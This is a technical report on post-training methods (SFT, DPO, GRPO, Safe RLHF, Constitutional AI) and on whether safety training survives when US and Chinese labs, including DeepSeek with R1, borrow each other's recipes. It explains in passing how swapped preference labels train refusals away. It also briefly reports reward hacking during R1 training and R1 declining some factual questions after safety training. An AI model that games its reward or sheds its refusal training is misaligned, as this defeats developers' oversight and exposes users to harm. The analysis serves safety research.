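# Whether safety training travels with shared post-training recipes between US and Chinese AI labs

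## What a post-training recipe contains and where its safety parts sit

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large collection of web pages, books and code. This phase is called pre-training. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or a reasoning model that writes out a long solution before it answers. A post-training recipe is the sequence of training steps, data and reward signals used to do this. AI labs in the United States and China publish many of their recipes and borrow heavily from each other's.

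Most modern recipes also have safety components, meaning any part intended to reduce harmful output. These include example refusals in the training data, filters on live traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find. A lab that borrows a recipe can leave these components out or replace them with its own to suit its rules and its country's law. For example, it can adopt the method that made a model good at mathematics without the components that made the model refuse to explain nerve-agent synthesis.

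Borrowing a post-training recipe is attractive because post-training has taken far less compute than pre-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a regularly revised textbook, puts the reinforcement learning behind R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, at 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model. The gains can still be large. When Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit) released a second version of its small OLMoE model with little changed except the post-training, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

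### Learning by imitation

A pre-trained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer instead. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues the next-token training on them, usually counting only the errors in the answer so that the model does not learn to write users' questions. General-purpose SFT dates from about 2021, when US groups, including Google with its FLAN dataset, showed that a model tuned on many written instructions could follow new ones.

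SFT is also the simplest way to do refusal training, which is any training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer adds harmful requests, such as requests for malware, to the examples and pairs each with a polite refusal. If the refusal data is poorly made, the model may start declining harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal.

The example answers can come from another model instead of people. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2023, Alpaca, Vicuna and other US projects used machine-written answers to make Meta's LLaMA model respond somewhat like ChatGPT. The student gets direct training in refusal only if the teacher's outputs include refusals, and a dataset of algebra solutions, for example, contains none.

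A newer variant, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, came from China. The student model generates its own answers and several specialist teacher models score them token by token, which merges the specialists' skills into one model. Lambert traces the first technical report on the modern version to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The US chipmaker Nvidia uses much the same recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialists. The method does not require any of the teachers to specialize in safety.

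### Learning from comparisons

Preference optimization makes use of the fact that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its modern shape in a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI in the US and DeepMind in the UK, who trained software agents to play Atari games using human comparisons of short clips. OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and the three-step procedure that later recipes build on.

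About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. OpenAI first ran SFT on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. For 33,000 prompts the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A reward model gives each answer a single score r, and training fits the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

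σ(r_a − r_b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of two points corresponds to a preference about 88% of the time. In the last step the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm named PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, published by OpenAI in 2017) shifted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting away from the SFT model discouraged it from exploiting quirks in the reward model. The labellers ended up preferring the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

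The founding recipe, used to train InstructGPT, contained almost no refusal training. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and they left teaching the model to refuse to later work. For the final evaluations, they had labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 of the same size when prompted to be as biased as possible. A lab that had copied the published method exactly in 2022 would have got a model that seldom refused.

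Chinese labs adopted the general scheme. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the conventional approach and cites InstructGPT for it.

In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, working mainly at Stanford University in the US, did away with the separate reward model. Their starting point is a piece of algebra. If a model maximizes reward subject to the drift penalty, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the extra term cancels. Direct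 preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the language model straight from pairs, each made up of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to a prompt x, by minimizing

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

averaged over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies with a harmful request. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the compliant answer, then with β at 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.63. Swap the two labels in the dataset and the same formula trains the refusal away just as readily.

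### GRPO, verifiable rewards and a worked refusal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is Chinese. DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about teaching a fairly small model mathematics. PPO needs an additional network, often as large as the model in training, to estimate how well an answer can be expected to score. GRPO drops that network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments), and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

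A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. As in PPO, a clipping rule discourages overly large updates, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

The rewards can come from a learned reward model, as in the DeepSeekMath experiments, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Rewards from such checks are called verifiable rewards. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" at Ai2, a US lab, in *Tülu 3* (November 2024), though researchers had trained models on automatic checks before. GRPO is now commonly used with verifiable rewards. In the set-up that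 *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, an automated verifier marks each solution 1 or 0, and GRPO converts the marks into advantages.

Nothing in the formula concerns safety. Suppose a user asks for help with something harmful, and the model samples four answers, two that refuse and two that comply. One developer scores them with a safety reward model, which is trained to rate answers as safe or unsafe and here gives each refusal 1 and each compliant answer 0. Another developer rewards only helpfulness, so each compliant answer gets 1 and each refusal gets 0.

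| Answer | Safety reward | Resulting advantage | Helpfulness reward | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Refusal B | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Compliance A | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Compliance B | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

In both columns the mean reward is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus 1. (Another convention for the standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would give advantages of about plus or minus 0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of convention among the things that affect the estimate.) The same code makes the first developer's model more likely to refuse and the second developer's model less likely to refuse.

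A developer who adds the two rewards together must choose how to weight them. With equal weights, all four answers score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If safety gets even slightly more weight, the advantages return to +1 for refusals and −1 for compliance, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Only the order of the scores matters in this two-way case. The scores also tie when the model refuses all four times, so a harmful prompt is useful for this kind of training only while the model still sometimes complies. This is one reason to keep collecting difficult prompts through red-teaming.

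The remaining possibility, that the training set contains no harmful requests, matters most for reasoning models. If the set contains only mathematics, the reward never scores an answer to a harmful request, so training neither rewards nor penalizes refusal.

That does not guarantee that earlier refusal training survives intact. The same parameters produce both the solutions and the refusals, and the drift penalty compares the two models only on the prompts in the training set. The last stage of Tülu 3 rewarded only mathematics and following instructions precisely. During it, the average score on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 at 8 billion parameters and from 89.0 to 88.3 at 70 billion, and rose from 85.5 to 86.7 at 405 billion. These changes are small, but the stage was short, with around 10,000 prompts by Lambert's count, so they are weak evidence about the much longer runs behind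 today's reasoning models.

What a model learns from GRPO, including any safety behavior, depends on the prompts and rewards. DeepSeek used it on mathematics alone in 2024 and later included a harmlessness reward model when training R1.

### Four layers a lab can copy separately

*DeepSeekMath* breaks every fine-tuning method down into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. The filter that a company puts around its finished product is a fourth layer, and a lab can copy any of the four without the others.

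The algorithm is the layer that labs publish most freely and the one with no safety content of its own. DPO and GRPO are published equations that a competent engineer can implement, and free software libraries include both.

Most refusal training is in the data. SFT uses harmful prompts paired with refusals, DPO uses pairs that rank a refusal above a compliant answer, and reinforcement learning uses harmful prompts. Labs usually don't release this data. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, had publicly available post-training data. Ai2 is an exception among US and Chinese developers because it published its post-training data, including the safety prompts.

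The reward layer contains safety reward models and guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as harmful. Developers tend to describe their reward models in a paragraph or two and withhold the models, although Ai2 released one with Tülu 3. Guard models are easier to obtain, and labs in both countries have published some online. A borrower can use a guard model to clean data or supply a reward during training, or to screen live traffic afterwards.

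The fourth layer, the deployment filter, screens live traffic. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a company offering a model only through its own servers can restrict what customers use it for, watch for misuse, cut off offenders and limit the rate of requests. These controls don't come with open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download, run and retrain. Whoever runs a downloaded copy gets the refusals trained into the parameters but has to supply any filter themselves. Tests of the developer's own chat service measure the model and filter together, so their results can differ from those of equally valid tests of the downloaded weights, which measure the model alone.

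To find out whether safety training travelled in a particular case, one has to ask four things:

1. What did the borrower copy?
2. Which safety component did the originator publish with it?
3. Did the borrower keep that component, drop it or replace it?
4. How did the resulting model behave?

The second question is needed to judge labs fairly. Discarding published refusal data is a choice about safety, but a lab that copies an algorithm published without such data had nothing to discard. The fourth question is needed as a check on the third, because a component can survive on paper but do little in practice, and a local replacement can work better than the original.

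It is often hard to find out what a company's recipe contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Companies that publish their weights may still disclose little about how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. US companies scored only slightly higher than others, and DeepSeek and Alibaba fell into the same middle group as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OPEN-1B* (2026) described the leading Chinese open-weight families, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, as having public weights but varying degrees of opacity about data and methods.

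Outsiders can therefore trace borrowing mainly through technical reports, released datasets, and the citations between them, which makes borrowing easier to find at labs that publish. If Ai2 or Nvidia adopts a Chinese method, a paper normally records it. If OpenAI or Anthropic did the same for a flagship model, outsiders might never learn of it, because neither has released the full training details of its leading models. Labs can also leave safety training out of a technical report, so a report with no safety section is poor evidence that the lab did none. Even a detailed report is usually the developer's own account, and *OPEN-1B* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify a training run unless the developer has made its computations exactly reproducible. When the documents lack the relevant details, the best remaining evidence is the finished model's behaviour, which can show that the model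 refuses requests but not where the refusals came from.

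## Helpful-and-harmless preference training, from Anthropic to Peking University

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it left teaching the model to refuse requests for later work. In April 2022, a month after OpenAI described that model, its US rival Anthropic published a recipe for training models to be harmless as well as helpful. Some of Anthropic's safety data later went to China along with the general method.

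For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a 52-billion-parameter model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two. The main round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added almost only helpfulness data.

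The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This is to be expected, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is usually one a harmlessness judge would reject. Anthropic therefore trained a single reward model on a mixture of both. The resulting assistant was still very helpful and much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone. Anthropic released the comparisons, now usually known as HH-RLHF. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training with DPO, lists their licence as MIT, which permits commercial use.

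*Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's open-weight model of that name, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta's annotators supplied more than a million comparisons, but Meta also trained the safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore be rewarded for helpfulness alone if its safety score was at least 0.15.

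### Anthropic's prompts with Chinese labels

Anthropic had also released transcripts of red-team attacks on its models, 38,961 by the count in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025). For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University drew more than 28,000 prompts from the opening questions in these conversations and in one other collection.

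The Peking University team kept Anthropic's prompts but replaced the answers and labels. Alpaca-7B, the Stanford model built on Meta's LLaMA, wrote new answers, and more than 70 crowdworkers judged them. Anthropic had let its workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, while the Peking University team gave its workers 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has nearly 334,000 safety labels on about 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs, plus about 362,000 comparisons on each of the two scales.

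BeaverTails came out in July 2023, the same month as Llama 2, and its experiments used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. So Peking University probably didn't get the idea of using separate models from Meta.

### Safe RLHF: a reward, a cost and a limit

In October 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues published the full method that goes with this data in *Safe RLHF*. They objected to recipes in which the developer sets the balance between helpfulness and harm by hand, citing Llama 2 as an example. They instead treated harm as a constraint, using a branch of reinforcement learning that researchers in robotics and other fields use to keep systems within safe bounds.

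Two models score each answer y to a prompt x. The reward model R(x, y) learns from the helpfulness rankings in the same way as InstructGPT's did. The cost model C(x, y) learns from the harmlessness rankings, with a higher score for the more harmful answer, and also from the safe and unsafe labels. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one, its training loss is

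L = −log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(x, y_l))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term puts the two answers in order. The other two fix the zero point, by pushing harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Without them, the cost model could tell which of two bomb recipes was worse but not that both were unacceptable.

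The language model then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

Here E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers, and d is a safety margin the developer chooses. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, setting the limit −d to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the other two.

To solve this, they use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that acts as the price of harm. The language model trains to maximize reward minus λ times cost, and λ itself changes as training goes on:

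ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ (average cost + d)

The constant α sets how fast λ changes. If the average cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so harm weighs more heavily in the next update. If the average cost is under the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

In the third round, λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. Suppose under these settings a user asks a borderline question, and the model can answer fully, with reward R = 5 and cost C = 1, or cautiously, with R = 2 and C = −1. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the reference model, each answer is worth (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where the division keeps the scale steady as λ changes.

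| Point in training | λ | Full answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| After five updates with the average cost at −1, which is 2 over the limit | 1.62 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| After one more update with the average cost at −5, which is 2 under the limit | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.41 |

At the start, training favours the full answer. After five updates over the limit, it favours the cautious one, and once the model as a whole is comfortably within the limit, it favours the full answer again. The two answers' scores never change; the preference switches when λ crosses 1.5. A developer using a fixed weight would have had to guess in advance whether to set it above or below 1.5.

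Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier.

The Peking University researchers started from Alpaca-7B. The first round's prompts came mainly from Anthropic's red-team data and a Chinese safety assessment. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that drew harmful answers. On their evaluation set, human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. The raters also found Beaver-v3 considerably more helpful than Alpaca, so it didn't get safer just by refusing everything.

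This is a large effect, but Alpaca was an easy starting point because it had no dedicated safety training. The team took some of the evaluation prompts from the same red-teaming rounds as the training prompts, holding back a tenth of them, and every conversation was a single question and answer. The result doesn't show how well Beaver-v3 would resist a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its refusals).

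The constraint itself also has a weakness. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a limit on every answer, then relaxed it to a limit on the average because the strict version was too hard to train. A model can meet an average limit while giving a few very harmful answers if its other answers are safe enough to offset them.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

Much of the same team went on to build a second dataset. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preference comparisons. They expanded the 14 harm categories to 19 and added three levels of severity:

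- Minor harm is short-term, and the person affected can recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention.
- Severe harm hits whole groups, lasts, and takes national or international resources to repair.

The levels draw on film and video-game age ratings, US emergency-management guidance and especially Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models.

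Anthropic's attack prompts matter much less here than in BeaverTails. A version of Meta's Llama 3 that the team had tuned on Alpaca's data wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and an "uncensored" open model wrote another 14%. Smaller models from the Llama family wrote the answers. Annotation combined AI judgement with that of 28 human annotators. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 assisted them. The labels and categories were local work, but US models supplied much of the raw text and some of the judgement.

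The team trained three Alpaca models, built on Llama 1, 2 and 3, and measured how often each model's answers beat those it gave before the training. Safe RLHF uses the "separate" labels below, which rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently. Ordinary RLHF uses the "single" labels, which give one overall preference.

| Training data | Alpaca-1: helpful / harmless | Alpaca-2: helpful / harmless | Alpaca-3: helpful / harmless |
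|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, separate labels | 76.8% / 83.7% | 78.7% / 63.8% | 74.9% / 77.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, single label | 81.4% / 86.1% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 82.5% / 86.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels | 87.3% / 86.5% | 87.4% / 94.0% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Separate labels did better than a single label in every column, but the training algorithm changed along with the labels, so it's unclear which of them helped. PKU-SafeRLHF also beat BeaverTails throughout. On harmlessness, the gap is under 3 points for Alpaca-1 and about 30 for Alpaca-2, probably because the answers in BeaverTails came from a first-generation Alpaca, while PKU-SafeRLHF has answers from all three generations. Preference data tends to work best on a model whose own answers resemble those in the data. If that explains the gap, a lab borrowing the dataset for a very different model should expect smaller gains than those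 in the bottom row. The dataset is also almost entirely in English, so it is easy to use abroad but less useful for a Chinese-language product.

### Who reused the method and the data

Researchers outside China worked on the algorithm's weak points. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. Chittepu and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the US, replaced the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Kim and colleagues, at LG AI Research in South Korea, turned the constrained problem into a form of DPO. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the moving multiplier. In China, the original group extended the method to models that also take images, in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025).

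*MidPO* (2025) presents one case in which a Safe RLHF model was overcautious about a safe request and another in which it gave a harmful answer to an unsafe one. Two examples picked to promote a competing method are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a model can keep to an average limit and still make both kinds of error.

Researchers use PKU-SafeRLHF widely, often alongside Anthropic's HH-RLHF. *Suan* applies DPO to both datasets. *More is Less* (2025) uses 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF samples for supervised fine-tuning and harmful prompts from HH-RLHF for a further test. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) pairs each dataset with a model from the other country, using the Chinese safety data to train the US-made Alpaca-7B and Anthropic's data to train a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

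Reusing a safety dataset can lose information that the original training method relied on. Each comparison in PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two answers, but both may be harmful. Safe RLHF accounts for this by also training its cost model on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. DPO uses only the pairs, so a lab that trains on the comparisons unchanged drops those labels and may teach its model to prefer a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful one in pairs where neither is a refusal.

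*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the problem by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, check about 43,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. It judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of them. That figure depends on the judge and the sample, since the dataset's own labels mark only about half of all answers unsafe. HH-RLHF had nearly the opposite fault. Its preferred answer was unsafe in 6.6% of pairs, but its rejected answer was safe in 87.2%, so most pairs offered little training signal about refusing. Only 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of HH-RLHF pairs had a safe answer preferred to an unsafe one. *SAFER* (2025) addresses this by relabelling PKU-SafeRLHF data. It uses Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier from Meta, to find prompts with at least one harmful answer, and GPT-4o-mini to choose the safe answer.

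All this reuse is in research papers. PKU-SafeRLHF's licence forbids commercial use, so it would not allow a US company to train a product on the dataset.

### Constitutional AI in DeepSeek-V3

Anthropic's next safety method also reached China, but with a different result. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human feedback, was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Each policy change also required new labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless model that explained its objections, using no human labels for harm.

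The procedure had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered red-team prompts, often harmfully. It then criticized each answer using a written principle, drawn from a list of about ten that Anthropic calls a constitution, and rewrote the answer. Anthropic used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picked the better one according to a principle. Anthropic combined these AI judgements about harm with human judgements about helpfulness, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning.

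Two years later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cited this paper for a different purpose. DeepSeek needed a reward for questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as creative writing. For these, the company says it used "the constitutional AI approach", with V3 itself judging the answers and several of its votes combined into a verdict. DeepSeek reports better performance in "subjective evaluations" as the benefit, without mentioning harm. The report says the reinforcement-learning prompts covered domains such as coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering, and none of the published benchmarks for the finished chat model tests whether it refuses harmful requests.

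On the published evidence, a method that Anthropic invented for harmlessness became a general source of feedback on quality. DeepSeek kept the AI judge but used it for the kind of judgement that Anthropic had left to people. Its report doesn't mention the critique-and-rewrite stage or publish any principles, but it says that adding further "constitutional inputs" can steer the model. Those inputs could include rules about harm, so DeepSeek may have done safety training that it chose not to describe.

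Bai and colleagues wanted AI feedback to help people supervise AI systems in general, and harmlessness was their test case, so the wider use was consistent with Anthropic's paper. As with GRPO, only the prompts and the standard of judgement make the method specific to safety.

V3 could probably have done the original job. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers, it scored 87.0 in the safety category and 89.5 with six votes combined, close to the 91.1 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high score doesn't mean that V3's own answers are safe, because a model can recognize a safe answer without giving one. The recipe for R1, which DeepSeek released a month after V3, did include a reward model trained specifically for safety and another for helpfulness.

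## DeepSeek-R1: the safety training inside the published recipe

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and an account of how it had trained the model. The company has since replaced R1 with newer models, but other labs built on R1's weights and recipe, so it matters how much safety training R1 had and how much of it others could copy. Nearly all the safety training that DeepSeek describes came at the very end of the process, and the company did not publish the details until eight months after the release.

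### Where safety enters the pipeline

R1 and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, both start from a pre-trained model named V3-Base. Some screening came before any post-training. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces a company statement that automatic filters remove hate speech, pornography and violence from the raw training data.

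DeepSeek's first step in post-training was an experiment called R1-Zero, described in the September 2025 *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek applied GRPO to V3-Base without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. The model generated 16 answers to each question, and simple programs checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek lists no harmful requests among the training questions, so R1-Zero had no safety training beyond any effect of the pre-training filters.

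R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 separately, in four stages.

| Stage | Main training material | Published safety content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT on V3-Base | Thousands of long worked solutions, drawn from R1-Zero and then tidied up | None |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding, science and logic problems with automatic checks | None |
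| 3. SFT, starting again from V3-Base | About 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others | None listed, though some may have come with data reused from V3 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems throughout, with general prompts added near the end | A safety reward model and about 12,000 harmlessness prompts |

DeepSeek started the third stage from the V3-Base weights again but kept the second-stage model's best solutions as training data. Any refusal behavior in R1 therefore comes from V3-Base or from the last two stages. About three-quarters of the third-stage samples are mathematics or code. Another 22% are "general", which DeepSeek describes as creative writing, question answering, role-play and similar tasks. Part of the general data came from V3's SFT set, which may well contain refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't say whether it does or which parts it reused.

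The fourth stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added the general prompts and the learned reward models only for the last 400, because longer training against such models led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. In an example from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, scores from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek reports no such problem with the safety reward model but applied the 400-step limit to both.

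Harmlessness prompts made up roughly 7–8% of the reinforcement-learning prompts. This is a range because the supplement lists 66,000 general prompts and 12,000 harmlessness prompts without making clear whether the 66,000 include the 12,000.

DeepSeek-R1 probably received less safety training than its 12,000 safety prompts suggest. The first reinforcement-learning stage used 32 questions per step, and DeepSeek says the second kept most of the same settings. If it also used 32 per step, its last 400 steps had room for 12,800 questions of all kinds. If 7–8% of those were safety prompts, there were only about a thousand, each answered 16 times. DeepSeek may have sampled safety prompts more heavily, but even if they made up half the questions, nearly half of the 12,000 would have gone unused.

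### The safety reward

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe under guidelines the company had set in advance. For comparison, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF has safety labels on 265,000 question-answer pairs.

The safety reward model scores each answer on its own, which avoids the problem of comparisons that rank one harmful answer above another.

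DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, to choose the better one. The judging prompt follows the format of Arena-Hard, a US-made benchmark. Its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and, where needed, creativity, with none for harm.

Every general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the set determined which reward model scored the answers. For a prompt in the safety set the total was

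reward = safety score + format score + language score

The format score checks that the reasoning is inside its markers. The language score is the share of the reasoning's words that are in the intended language. DeepSeek added it to stop R1 from mixing languages.

This arrangement is simpler than those in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF, which can both penalize a harmful answer to a prompt that nobody tagged as risky. R1's recipe doesn't penalize harmfulness in answers to prompts in the helpfulness set. On a prompt in the safety set, a curt refusal can score as high as a careful answer that explains the danger, unless DeepSeek's unpublished guidelines penalize it. So the method depends heavily on how well DeepSeek sorted its prompts.

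Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can amplify small score differences unrelated to safety. Suppose R1 refuses a harmful request in all 16 answers, and all 16 get the same safety and format scores. Any small differences in the language score then determine the advantages, and the division scales them up to the usual size. The update on that prompt trains R1 to stick to one language without teaching it anything about refusing.

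DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final answer alone, but harmlessness on both the reasoning and the final answer. Anyone who runs the open weights can read the reasoning, so a poison recipe that appears there is disclosed even if the final answer is a refusal.

The safety training lowered R1's score on at least one benchmark. DeepSeek's original report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, compared with 68.0% for V3. The company attributed the lower score mainly to R1 declining to answer some questions after "safety RL", and said R1 could have scored over 70% without it. It didn't say which questions R1 declined. They might have been politically sensitive, or R1 might have become too cautious.

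### What DeepSeek disclosed, and when

The January report covers harmlessness training in part of one paragraph. It states that the last stage aimed at harmlessness as well as helpfulness and that DeepSeek assessed the reasoning as well as the answer, but it does not give the amount of safety data. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis of AI companies' safety reporting from the US non-profit FAR.AI, described R1 at that point as "lacking any reported safety evaluation".

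The version that went through peer review at *Nature* has far more.

| Subject | January 2025 | September 2025, with supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness as a goal of the last stage | Stated | Stated |
| Data for the safety reward model | No details | 106,000 prompts with labelled answers |
| Harmlessness prompts in reinforcement learning | No number | About 12,000 |
| Length of training with preference rewards | No details | Last 400 of 1,700 steps |
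| Filter around DeepSeek's own service | Not described | Procedure and full review prompt |
| Safety tests | None | Six public benchmarks, an in-house test, 50 further languages and jailbreaks |
| Effect of safety training on Chinese SimpleQA | Explained | Scores given, explanation gone |
| Safety data, labelling guidelines and safety reward model | Not released | Not released |

The last row matters most to a lab that wants to copy the recipe. Such a lab can rebuild the reasoning stages from public mathematics problems and a program that checks answers. Rebuilding the safety stage would require it to find its own harmful prompts, write its own rules about what counts as unsafe, label about 100,000 answers and train a reward model on them. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1, and it has published samples of its training data.

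Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether lawyers, students or another AI model labelled the answers safe or unsafe, either. Stanford CRFM gave the company zero for disclosing the sources of its new human-made data, the instructions it gave the people who made it, and their pay and working conditions. Those scores cover all of DeepSeek's human-made data, not only the safety labels.

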